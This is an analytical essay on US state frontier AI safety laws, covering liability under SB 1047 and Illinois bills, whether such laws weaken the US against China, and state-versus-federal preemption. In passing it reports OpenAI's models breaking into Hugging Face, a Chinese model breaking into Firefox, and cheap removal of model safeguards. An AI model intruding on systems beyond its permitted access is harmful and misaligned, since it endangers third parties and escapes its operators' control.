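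Suppose an engineer skips a safety test without telling anyone, and the AI model later injures someone. The company may be liable, but the chief executive has a good defence if she had no reason to know. If she instead knew that the model had failed a test, ordered staff to hide the result and insisted on releasing it, a victim could try to sue her personally. The victim could do so with or without an AI safety law, and a false compliance statement she had signed would make the case against her easier to prove.

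A court can sometimes hold owners liable for their company's obligations, usually when they have used the company to avoid obligations or have failed to treat it as a separate business. Under a related rule in SB 1047, a court could have held affiliated companies jointly liable if they had deliberately and unreasonably structured themselves to limit liability, and this would prevent the state from recovering what it was owed. The rule was aimed at large companies that might place a model in a subsidiary with no assets, and was unlikely to affect a founder who had simply incorporated a startup.

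### Illinois and liability for catastrophes

In 2026 the dispute shifted from whether to add liability to whether to remove some of it. State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced Illinois's SB 3444 on 4 February, according to PPC Land (2026). OpenAI publicly supported it in April.

The bill would have protected a frontier developer from liability for "critical harms" if it had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports. Quartz (2026) reported that critical harms included the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, at least $1 billion in property damage, and the use of AI to develop a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The protection would have covered models trained with more than $100 million of computing power.

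The word "recklessly" in SB 3444 would have made it harder for victims to win a lawsuit. A reckless developer knows of a serious risk and goes ahead without justification, while a negligent one may only have failed to take reasonable precautions. If a company skipped an important test because it was in a hurry and a disaster resulted, victims might win a negligence case under existing law. Under SB 3444, they would have had to show that the company knew about the danger and ignored it. A company that released a model after seeing it fail the test could still have been liable.

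The protection also applied only to the most severe harms, so victims of an accident that injured 200 people might have lost the right to sue a careless developer, even though victims of one that injured 20 could have sued. Startups would have gained little, because a company whose model fell below the spending threshold would have remained liable for negligence.

In *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026), Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, said the bill set a "very low" bar for companies. She said the law does not usually require intent or recklessness for highly dangerous activities, and often ignores the company's state of mind. Gabriel Weil of Touro University, who has worked with legislators on bills to increase developers' liability, called the approach "pretty indefensible". He objected that a company would get near-total protection in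 return for a weak requirement to publish a plan.

OpenAI argued that the bill would reduce serious risks while still letting people and businesses use the technology. The publication requirement might have encouraged some safety work, but Munis found no provision to enforce it. A developer could also have met the bill's requirements by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety rules or by making a suitable agreement with a federal agency, according to BillTrack50's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*. OpenAI had already said it would sign the European code of practice, so it could probably have qualified with little extra effort.

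Anthropic opposed SB 3444, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability", and supported SB 3261. That bill would have required developers to publish plans for public safety and child protection, and created a system for reporting incidents. It would also have made developers liable if a model caused a child's death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress, including through self-harm. Such harms to individual children were well outside the scope of SB 1047 and SB 53.

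Experts told Munis that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass. The Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026) shows that the bill went to the Senate's AI and Social Media committee on 18 February, and it was still in the Senate when OpenAI backed it. A different frontier safety bill, SB 315, reached Governor JB Pritzker, who signed it on 6 July. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315, according to the Springfield Business Journal. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* described the events in Illinois as a sign that the company was adapting to the changing politics of AI regulation.

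SB 315 gives developers no protection from lawsuits over catastrophes. The version the Senate passed expressly preserves people's existing legal rights but does not create a new right for private citizens to sue over violations of the act. The Daily Herald reported that legislators added this limit by amendment. Only the Attorney General can seek the act's main civil penalties.

Ninia Linero of TechNet objected to the audit requirement in May, telling legislators that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. The Senate's text partly addresses this objection, since auditors would check whether the developer complies with its legal duties and its own safety protocol and would not have to certify that a model is safe. Auditors may not have a financial interest in the developer, and their pay may not depend on what they find.

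A large developer must publish a redacted audit report within 30 days of receiving it. Publishing the report could increase the developer's exposure to lawsuits, even though the act creates no private right to sue. If an auditor reported that a company had ignored part of its protocol and the same failure later injured someone, the victim could try to use the report as evidence of negligence. A report that found no violations could help the company defend itself.

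## Whether safety rules weaken the United States against China

A legislator who thought SB 1047 was well drafted and fair to startups could still have voted against it for fear of helping China. Andreessen Horowitz raised that fear in its August 2024 letter, writing that Chinese companies were "rapidly catching up" and that this was "the worst time" for new burdens. According to Transformer, the firm also said on its campaign website that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI development".

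OpenAI has used the China argument against state AI laws in general. In March 2025 it asked the Trump administration to shield developers from them, and warned that China could benefit from American companies "having to comply with overly burdensome state laws" (Fortune, 2025). That August it asked Newsom to imagine the Space Race if state-by-state rules had hindered California's aerospace industry (OpenAI, 2025). Trump made a similar argument in his executive order of December 2025, that American AI companies must be free of cumbersome regulation to win.

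In November 2025, Jensen Huang, who runs the chip designer Nvidia, told the Financial Times that "China is going to win the AI race". He complained that American states might produce "50 new regulations" while Beijing subsidised electricity for companies that used Chinese chips. Axios' *Nvidia CEO says China on track "to win the AI race"* (2025) reports that he softened this within hours, saying that China was "nanoseconds behind". A week earlier he had said the United States was "well ahead". Huang also had a commercial interest in China, a market he valued at $50 billion, where the administration was still barring Nvidia from selling its most advanced products.

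Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. Leadership in AI matters for national security and wealth.
2. The American lead over China is small enough to lose.
3. State safety laws slow American developers by a meaningful amount.
4. Chinese developers bear no equal burden.
5. The laws bring no benefit that makes up for the lost ground.

If all five claims are true, the laws do more harm than good. But a narrow US lead over China is no reason to oppose the laws if they barely slow anyone down.

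Opponents often combine this argument with one about California's economy. NVCA's *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024) emphasized the tax revenue, office construction and jobs that AI startups bring to the state. Those are real interests, but if a company moves from San Francisco to Austin, California loses jobs and tax revenue without China gaining anything.

### What the race is for

Supporters and opponents of safety rules agree that the United States should lead in AI, but they disagree about what leading means. Anthropic, which endorsed SB 53, argues that democracies must lead because authoritarian governments would otherwise shape the rules for AI and use the best models for repression.

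Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D* (Chan, 2026) describes a Chinese effort, running from chips to applications, to put AI to use. If wealth comes mostly from using AI, a few months' lead among the best models matters less than how many hospitals and factories adopt it. The frontier laws put no duties on hospitals or factories.

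A short lead matters more in security, because whoever first has a model that can find unknown software flaws can repair their own systems, or attack other people's, before anyone else is ready.

### How small the lead is

Most current estimates of the gap between American and Chinese AI compare closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, with open-weight ones. This comparison works as a rough measure because the best closed models are American and the best open-weight models are Chinese.

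*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes each leading open-weight model's score on an index that combines many tests and finds the day a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model, had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind closed models by the same measure.

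The research group Epoch AI, using its own index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. Other methods give different answers:

- *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months where the questions were public but eight to ten where they were private. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private figure may be closer to the truth.
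- In hacking, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, measured the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Zhipu.
- AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, found a gap of four to seven months for slightly older Chinese models, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

Stanford University's annual AI survey went further in 2026, concluding that China "appears to have nearly erased any U.S. lead", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*. According to *US vs China*, an anonymous online compilation, the survey put the performance gap at 2.7 percentage points, down from at least 17.5 in early 2023. Those figures are based on a website where users vote for the better of two answers, and users may not notice which model is stronger when the question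 is easy.

These estimates exclude models that American companies have built but not released, so the true lead is probably longer. It may also be growing. In November 2026, Washington and the American developers acted against Chinese companies' reliance on smuggled Nvidia chips, Nvidia chips rented in other countries, and the outputs of American models. Parekh (2026), in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, expects the lead to reach nine months as a result. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gives nine months as an upper limit.

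Even nine months is short by the standards of most industries. The opponents are right that the lead is small.

### American companies on Chinese models

A report dated 20 November 2026 by the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party describes a kind of competition in which the United States is already behind. It found that American businesses are taking up Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best American ones (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

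Airbnb runs adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States to help handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families and estimates that replacing one model built into a larger system would take six months, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Neither company had paid a Chinese developer, so sales figures would not include most of this use.

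Safety laws could in principle make the problem worse if fear of liability led American developers to keep their weights private. But the chairmen attribute China's success to price, state support and Chinese developers' copying of American models. They want the government to help build an American alternative, share information about threats and punish the copying. None of the headings in their findings or recommendations mentions state safety laws.

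The timing also suggests that state laws did not cause the shift toward Chinese open models. In July 2024 an American open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, was only 71 days behind the best closed model, by Raschka's measure. By August 2025 Huang was saying that China made the vast majority of the leading open models. No American state had a frontier safety law in force between those dates. The threat of one might have discouraged some releases, although Newsom vetoed SB 1047 during that period. Amazon published Ergo's weights on 1 December 2026, eleven months after SB 53 took effect.

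### How much the laws slow developers

SB 53 mostly requires large developers to do things they had already started doing. Anthropic and OpenAI published safety protocols in 2023, Google DeepMind followed in 2024 and Meta in early 2025. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised governments they would publish such documents. Developers reported less consistently on individual models. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety information about three weeks later. SB 53 requires large developers to publish this reporting by the time they release the model.

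The law adds some reporting duties and makes the protocols binding. Complying costs little for companies this large, but time matters more than money in a race, and a law can slow companies down in two ways.

Preparing documents can delay each release. If it held up every American model by a week, the 93-day lead on Raschka's measure would fall to 86 days and stay there, because the delays would not add up from one model to the next.

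Safety rules can also slow the research itself, and that loss accumulates. Suppose developers in both countries now improve their models at the same pace, and a law then slows the Americans by 5%. They would lose about 18 days of progress a year, and China would close the 93-day American lead in 93 ÷ 0.05 = 1,860 days, or roughly five years. With a 20% slowdown, it would take about fifteen months.

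SB 53 seems much more likely to cause delays of the first kind, because most of its requirements concern documents and reports. The 2024 bill, SB 1047, could have caused both kinds, because it imposed requirements before training and banned dangerous releases. The China argument was therefore stronger against SB 1047 than against the laws that California and New York later enacted.

The calculation also assumes that Chinese developers would keep their pace if American developers slowed down. The House chairmen say that federal investigations found major Chinese developers using fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models and reproduce those models' abilities. To the extent that Chinese progress depends on copying, delaying an American release would delay some Chinese models too.

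OpenAI, which had warned most often about state laws, now seems less worried. After its models broke into Hugging Face, it asked California for stricter rules, and on 9 September 2026 it endorsed four more state bills, according to Nair (2026). One would require independent risk assessments and another would set standards for AI auditors. OpenAI may have wanted to repair its reputation, or to have its rivals bear the same costs. Either way, it would have had little reason to ask for such rules if it expected them to help China take the lead.

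### The industry since January 2026

American developers kept setting capability records during 2026, when any serious damage from SB 53 might have started to show. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored 174 on Epoch AI's index of general capability, five points above the previous best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, note that this was higher than expected from the earlier trend. Anthropic and OpenAI are both based in San Francisco and subject to the law's heavier duties.

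Investment also grew. The largest American technology companies were on course to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, or 2% of the country's economic output, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Chinese open-weight models did not get closer to the American frontier on Epoch AI's index. Their average lag has been four months since January, compared with three months in an Epoch AI estimate from before the law took effect.

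These figures rule out a collapse, but they can't show that the law had no effect. Too much else changed in the same year:

- Companies had ordered many of their chips and data centres before Newsom signed the bill.
- Demand for AI was rising so quickly that investment could have grown despite a moderate burden.
- AI tools were speeding up AI research, which may have hidden any time lost to compliance.
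- Export controls were holding back the Chinese companies that serve as the comparison.
- Trump's order had told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, so some companies may have expected SB 53 not to last.

The change from three months to four is also within the range that one well-timed release could produce.

Company locations are even weaker evidence of the effect of safety rules. Andreessen Horowitz warned in 2024 that SB 1047 would drive developers out of California, noting that Tesla and Hewlett Packard Enterprise had already moved their headquarters to Texas. Both companies announced their moves before 2022, when California had no frontier AI law. The state's taxes, housing costs and other regulations were reasons to leave then and still are, so a count of departures since January 2026 would not isolate the effect of SB 53.

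Leaving California might not exempt a developer from the state's safety rules. SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the model it trains, not by where its offices are. Andreessen Horowitz argued that a state cannot regulate conduct beyond its borders, and if courts agreed, a developer could avoid such a law by leaving. Wiener argued that SB 1047 would apply to developers outside California too. If he is right, a developer in Texas that sells to Californians has the same duties as one in San Francisco, and can avoid them only by giving up the California market.

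In 2024 Apple and Meta held back AI products from the European Union, which Andreessen Horowitz cited as a precedent for developers withdrawing from California. But European privacy and competition rules govern how products handle people's data and work with rivals' services, while SB 53 does not regulate product design. A developer that withdrew from California would lose millions of customers and avoid only some paperwork.

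### What China requires of its own developers

China has had binding AI rules for longer than any American state has had a frontier safety law. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023 and apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Content must uphold "core socialist values", and a provider whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities.

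Under a Chinese technical standard from February 2024, AI providers are expected to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, including subversion, discrimination and copyright infringement. At least 90% of the sampled answers have to be acceptable. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content.

Neither California nor New York requires developers to pass such a test, so in this respect a Chinese company launching a chatbot at home faces a heavier burden than OpenAI does in California. Chinese developers reached the positions Raschka measured while the Chinese rules were in force.

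However, the Chinese measures mostly serve political control, and they exempt research and development not offered to the public in China. A company can train a model and publish its weights for foreigners to download without meeting the rules for domestic services. China's main document on catastrophic risks, the AI Safety Governance Framework of 2024, discusses misuse for weapons and loss of control, but it is guidance without penalties. The opponents' fourth premise is therefore wrong about regulation in general but mostly right about the risks that SB 53 addresses.

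The American laws do not exempt foreign companies either. Alibaba's revenue is far above $500 million, so if it trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and offered it in California, the text of SB 53 would seem to cover it. Collecting a penalty would be difficult, especially from a Chinese developer that has no American office and only posts its model weights online.

### What studies of other regulation found

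The best evidence that technology rules can harm innovation comes from Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. It governs almost every organisation that handles Europeans' personal data, and fines can reach 4% of worldwide revenue.

*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman, 2018) compares European technology startups with American ones before and after the GDPR took effect. Relative to the American startups, the European ones closed 17.6% fewer deals a week, and the average deal raised 39.6% less. The comparison controls for changes that affected both places, such as a worldwide fall in investment. It would exaggerate the damage if investors moved money from Europe to America, because American investment would rise as European investment fell. The data also end a few months after the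 law took effect, when uncertainty was probably at its worst.

In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. They found that GDPR led about a third of available apps to leave, and that the arrival of new apps fell by half. Using an economic model, they estimated that users lost about a third of the value they had got from apps in the long run. Almost any app in the store could reach Europeans, so the study had no unaffected group for comparison and relied heavily on the timing of the changes.

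The GDPR results are large, but they are a poor guide to the effects of SB 53. The GDPR hurt young, small companies most, and they had to meet the same basic rules as Google. SB 53 largely exempts such companies. A broad state law on everyday uses of AI would be much more like the GDPR.

A study of French labour law is a closer comparison because it concerns a threshold. French companies take on many extra obligations when they reach 50 employees. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, by Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen (2023), found that companies just below that size innovated less, apparently because growing had become more expensive. It estimated that the rules reduced innovation across the economy by about 5.4%. Most of the loss was in minor improvements, and major inventions were much less affected. A startup approaching $500 million in revenue has a similar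 reason to hesitate before growing further. But a company growing that fast is unlikely to turn away customers to avoid publishing a safety protocol. The French threshold also affected thousands of companies.

In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024), Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, attributes Europe's weakness in technology to causes other than regulation. She points to a market still divided by language and national law, shallow capital markets, bankruptcy rules that punish failure, and less success than the United States in attracting skilled immigrants. American companies dominated search, social media and online retail well before the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in 2018, which supports her argument.

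Bradford's argument concerns why a large gap opened over decades. It doesn't contradict the finding that Europe lost some startups and apps because of the GDPR, and a country with a 93-day lead might worry about small losses that Europe could ignore. Her account does show that the strictness of a country's rules is unlikely to decide a technology race on its own.

### Chips, electricity and people

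The gap in computing power between the United States and China is far larger than any SB 53 could plausibly cause. Since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues.

Epoch AI also used satellite images to study a Huawei data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the site's capacity from its rooftop cooling equipment and Huawei's chip sales. The estimate is equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. The world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about fourteen times as much capacity.

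Horinger does not lack electricity. Cottier and Bye attribute Huawei's weakness in chips to American export controls, which keep advanced chips and the machines for making them out of China. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, calculate that Huawei will produce about 25 times less computing power than Nvidia, and think it unlikely to catch up by 2030 while the controls last. That makes Huang an awkward witness for the case against state laws, because selling China more Nvidia chips would attack the largest American advantage. (Anthropic, which argues that the lead depends on keeping American computing power from China, competes with the Chinese models that the controls hold back.)

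Chips are scarce in the United States too. CNAS (2026), a Washington research institute, says chip production limits how fast computing power can grow, because new factories take years to build. Writing a safety protocol uses no chips, and testing a model usually takes far fewer chips than training it. While chips remain the bottleneck, safety paperwork would delay the next model only if it were very slow.

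China has the advantage in electricity. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Tian and Wen, 2026) describes a huge expansion of Chinese power generation that could help the country narrow the gap. American data centres used more electricity than Chinese ones in 2024, at 184 to 231 terawatt-hours against 140, according to ARI's *The Weakest Link*, but the Carnegie Endowment warns that grid capacity, permits and political opposition are increasingly limiting new American projects. The state and local rules that matter here govern power lines and land, so repealing SB 53 would not connect more data centres to the grid.

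The two countries also compete for researchers. Huang has said that half of the world's AI researchers are in China. The think tank MacroPolo compiled its Global AI Talent Tracker from data on researchers who had papers at a leading AI conference in 2022. The Tracker found that 47% of the strongest researchers had earned their first degree in China, but only 28% worked there, while 42% worked in the United States. The United States therefore relies partly on attracting and keeping people who grew up in China, which is a matter for immigration policy.

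### Whether safety helps or hurts in the race

The opponents' last premise is that nothing offsets the competitive loss from safety rules. Supporters reply that accidents set an industry back further than precautions do. Boeing, for example, hurried its 737 MAX into service to compete with Airbus, and two crashes killed 346 people. China's regulator was the first to ground the aircraft, in March 2019, and others soon followed. Boeing's deliveries fell from 806 airliners in 2018 to 380 in 2019, and Airbus took the lead. A catastrophe involving an American AI model could similarly drive away customers, or lead to emergency rules much harsher than SB 53.

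Nobody knows how likely that is, or how much a disclosure law reduces the chance of it. There is also evidence against the idea that customers reward safety. Airbnb and DoorDash chose Chinese models for their price and performance, despite years of warnings from American officials about Chinese technology. Trust may matter more to banks, hospitals and governments, where one failure can be very expensive.

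Supporters can answer more directly by pointing to the security provisions. SB 53 requires large developers to explain in their protocols how they protect unreleased model weights from theft. Anyone who stole those weights would have the finished model without paying to train it, and a theft by China could quickly erase the American lead. If the race matters as much as opponents say, a rule that makes developers state their defences and keep to them helps the United States.

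Release rules are harder to judge. The House chairmen report that users can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's latest model for a few thousand dollars. Bogaart and colleagues describe an Epoch AI experiment in which Zhipu's GLM 5.3 broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Opponents can fairly say that restraint by American developers does little good if a Chinese company publishes a similar model six months later. Supporters can answer that software companies can use those six months to repair the flaws that the American models find.

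### What evidence would settle it

Opponents would have a much stronger case if they could name a model that SB 53 delayed. The best data would be the dates when each developer finished training, completed safety tests and released each model, for the two years on either side of January 2026. If the time between finishing training and release grew at companies with the law's heavier duties but stayed the same at American companies below $500 million in revenue, the law would be the likely cause. If it grew everywhere, the cause was probably something else. Developers have these records but have not published them.

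AI companies could also count the staff and computing power they assign to work they do only because the law requires it. Needing a few lawyers and engineers for compliance at a company with thousands of employees would not put the American lead at risk, but taking up much of the time of the researchers who build the models might.

Illinois's audit requirement, which begins in 2028, will provide another test of the third premise. The premise will gain the support it now lacks if American releases slow that year while Chinese releases do not, and no change in chip supply explains the difference.

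## Whether many state laws cost more than one federal law

When Huang complained about "50 new regulations," he was objecting to the number of laws rather than the content of any one of them. This patchwork argument is that a company trains one model and offers it nationwide over the internet, so if every state sets its own duties, the company has to track and meet all of them. If it cannot treat customers in different states differently, it has to follow the strictest state's rule everywhere, so one state's legislature makes policy for people who never elected it.

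The cost of extra state laws depends mainly on how much they overlap, so the number of laws is a poor measure of the burden. Suppose, purely for illustration, that writing and following a safety protocol costs a developer $5 million a year. If other states copy the first state's law, each might add $250,000 for filings and legal review. Complying in three states would then cost $5.5 million a year, and complying in all fifty would cost $17.25 million. If each state instead required a different protocol, complying in all fifty would cost $250 million.

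### California and New York, duty by duty

Two laws conflict if a company cannot obey both, as when one state requires it to keep records for five years and another requires it to delete them after one. Laws can also differ without conflicting if following the stricter one satisfies both. The table draws on Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* (2026) and Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

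| Duty | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | Relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety protocol | Describe how the developer "approaches" ten topics | Describe how it "handles" the same topics | Repeats |
| Report on each new model | By the time of release | Same | Repeats |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months by default, to emergency services office | Same schedule, to financial services office | Repeats, with a second recipient |
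| Incident report | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | Differs; the earlier report satisfies both |
| Incident with imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | Repeats |
| Ownership filing and fee | None | Required of large developers | New York only |
| Protection for safety staff who report dangers | Yes, with an anonymous channel at large developers | None | California only |
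| Academic research | No exemption | Exempts accredited universities in New York | Differs; no conflict |

None of these duties conflict. A developer can write one protocol, publish one report for each model and send any incident report to both states within 72 hours. The remaining burdens are New York's ownership filing, California's staff protections and the cost of dealing with two regulators.

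Lawyers have nevertheless disagreed about how similar the two laws are. IAPP's *The new frontier* calls New York's amendment an example of the "Sacramento Effect", in which other states copy California. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* calls the result "another unique state standard". The laws have similar definitions and require similar main documents, but their deadlines and filing requirements differ. Most of the work is in preparing the documents, so the first description is the better guide to cost.

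However, a large developer that broke its protocol could face penalties of up to $1 million each in California, New York and Illinois for a first violation, or $3 million in total. For a later violation, the total could reach $7 million. Regulators could also interpret identical wording differently, and Cooley warns that the New York office's rules may create further differences between the states.

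The claim that the strictest state sets the rule for the whole country is largely true. Illinois will require an audit of a developer's protocol, and because the developer has only one protocol, the audit will in effect cover the whole country. The same is true of the reporting deadline. Duties like these add some paperwork. A state ban on releasing a dangerous model would be far more serious, because a developer can block a state's residents from a service on its own servers but cannot keep published open weights out of a single state. The patchwork argument was therefore stronger against SB 1047 and the June 2025 text of the RAISE Act, which included such bans, than it is against the laws that have been enacted.

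Many startups sell products covered by state laws on hiring, chatbots or personal data. These laws vary more from state to state than the three frontier laws do, and they apply to far more companies. A federal law that replaced only the frontier laws would do almost nothing for these startups.

### What the cost estimates measure

The best-known estimate of the cost of a patchwork of state laws is about privacy. In 2022 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank with large technology companies among its funders, estimated that fifty state privacy laws would cost $98 billion to $112 billion a year, or more than $1 trillion over ten years. It assumed that every state would pass a law, though only three had at the time, and counted what each law would cost businesses in other states.

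That figure, like other costs of privacy law, cannot be applied to frontier AI. It also doesn't measure what preemption would save, since a federal law has costs too. In 2019 the same foundation estimated that one strict federal privacy law would cost about $122 billion a year, and a more limited one about $6 billion. The 2019 and 2022 studies counted different things, so their totals are not strictly comparable. But by the foundation's own estimates, how demanding a law is can affect costs at least as much as how many legislatures pass one.

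A useful estimate for frontier AI would start by comparing a developer's costs under one law with the same developer's costs under three. The developers have that information, and SB 53 has been in force for eleven months.

### The argument from interstate commerce

Opponents also argue that the Constitution already forbids much state regulation of AI. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states, and the Supreme Court has long held that this power limits state laws even where Congress has not legislated. Under this doctrine, called the dormant commerce clause, a state generally may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a court can also strike down an even-handed law whose burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" in relation to its local benefits.

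Industry lawyers have often made a third argument, that a state may not pass a law that in practice controls business elsewhere. This would be a strong argument against state AI laws, because almost any duty on a model sold nationally affects other states.

In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court greatly weakened the constitutional argument against state laws that impose costs on businesses in other states. California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small enclosures. Nearly all the pork eaten in California comes from other states, so most of the cost fell on farmers elsewhere. The producers asked for a nearly automatic rule against laws with such out-of-state effects, and all nine justices refused.

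The producers also lost on the *Pike* test, but only by five votes to four, and the majority disagreed about why. Some thought judges had no way to weigh farmers' costs against Californians' moral objections. Others thought the producers had not shown a substantial burden. The test survived, so a developer with better evidence of harm could still bring a case under it.

A dormant Commerce Clause challenge to SB 53 would be hard to win. The law treats developers in California and Texas alike, which makes discrimination difficult to argue, and it mostly requires documents that large developers were already writing. New York's act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. SB 53 has no such clause, but Cooley notes that California courts generally presume that state laws don't apply outside California. A ban on release would be more vulnerable to a challenge,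 especially if it covered open-weight models. The farmers in *Ross* could raise separate pigs for California, but a developer can't easily keep open weights out of one state.

Congress has much more power to override state laws than courts have when no federal statute applies. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down a California ban on selling meat from pigs that could not walk, because Congress had already passed a statute on slaughterhouses that displaced state rules. Opponents of state AI laws have wanted a federal statute that would similarly displace those laws since 2025.

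### The moratorium and the defence bill

The first attempt was a moratorium that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Republicans put it in the 2025 budget bill, and Senator Ted Cruz of Texas led the effort in the Senate. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the moratorium covered laws that "limit," "restrict" or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, but spared laws that helped companies deploy them. A compromise to cut the period to five years collapsed, and on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

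That margin overstates the opposition to preemption. Cruz voted for removal once the compromise had failed, and several senators who did the same have since supported a federal standard. Nearly every senator rejected a particular bargain, which offered no federal safety rules in return for giving up the state laws. The rules were missing partly because the bargain was in a budget bill. Such a bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, but its contents have to concern taxes and spending, so a detailed safety regime would not have fit.

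Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republican lawmakers were circulating new preemption language in November 2025. House leaders considered adding it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Trump demanded "one Federal Standard" in place of fifty state regimes. But no standard was ready to go into the bill, and in early December the leaders left preemption out.

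### What the executive order could do

Trump signed his executive order on state AI laws days later. An executive order instructs federal agencies and cannot repeal a state law. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* points out that this one did not preempt any. An act of Congress can override state law, as can a regulation that Congress has authorised an agency to make.

The order therefore worked through the agencies, and most of them were slow. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, recounts that their deadline was 11 March 2026 and that only the Justice Department met it, by setting up a task force in January to sue states. By late June three other agencies had not done what the order asked:

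- The Commerce Department had not published its list of "onerous" state laws, or the notice that would deny those states certain federal broadband money.
- The Federal Communications Commission was waiting for that list before considering a national disclosure standard for AI models.
- The Federal Trade Commission had not explained when its power over deceptive business practices overrides state AI laws.

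The threat to broadband money could have influenced legislators even without a court ruling. It does not seem to have deterred many, since ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found in June that states were increasingly regulating AI anyway. A disclosure standard from the communications regulator would also have faced an obvious legal challenge, because Congress wrote its powers for telephones, broadcasting and cable.

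The order contained no safety standard. In March 2026 the White House took the effort back to Congress, the only branch that could settle the matter, with a legislative framework that asked lawmakers to preempt state laws imposing "undue burdens".

### The Colorado case

The Justice Department's one success by June was against Colorado's AI Act, a law quite unlike SB 53. Passed in 2024, the act required companies, including many ordinary businesses, to guard against discrimination when they used AI for important decisions such as hiring and lending. Governor Jared Polis signed it with doubts, and legislators had already postponed it.

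Elon Musk's company xAI sued in federal court on 9 April 2026 to block enforcement of Colorado's AI act. Two weeks later the Justice Department joined the case against the state. According to Jung, Colorado's attorney general agreed that day to pause enforcement, and the court blocked enforcement entirely three days later. The legislature then replaced the act with a narrower one, SB 189.

The state had agreed to the pause, so the case is weak evidence that the courts accept the administration's constitutional argument. It more strongly suggests that a lawsuit can end a law that the state's own governor wants changed. SB 53 and the RAISE Act have firmer support in their own states. Jung adds that the Justice Department relied on a private company to sue in Colorado and would find it harder to bring such cases alone. OpenAI and Anthropic have supported the RAISE Act, so neither is likely to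 sue over it. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* says it is unclear whether the administration will challenge any of the three frontier laws.

Colorado got no federal rule in exchange. Its residents were left with whatever protection the narrower state law gave them.

### The June draft

The first serious proposal in Congress to trade federal rules for limits on state laws came on 4 June 2026, when Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. Other proposals that spring had offered less. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft would have overridden state laws that conflicted with it. A bill by Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell would have given a legal basis to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests AI models, and had it help agencies develop voluntary practices. Jung thinks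 that bill could have displaced state laws by implication. This seems doubtful, since a company can follow both voluntary advice and a state law.

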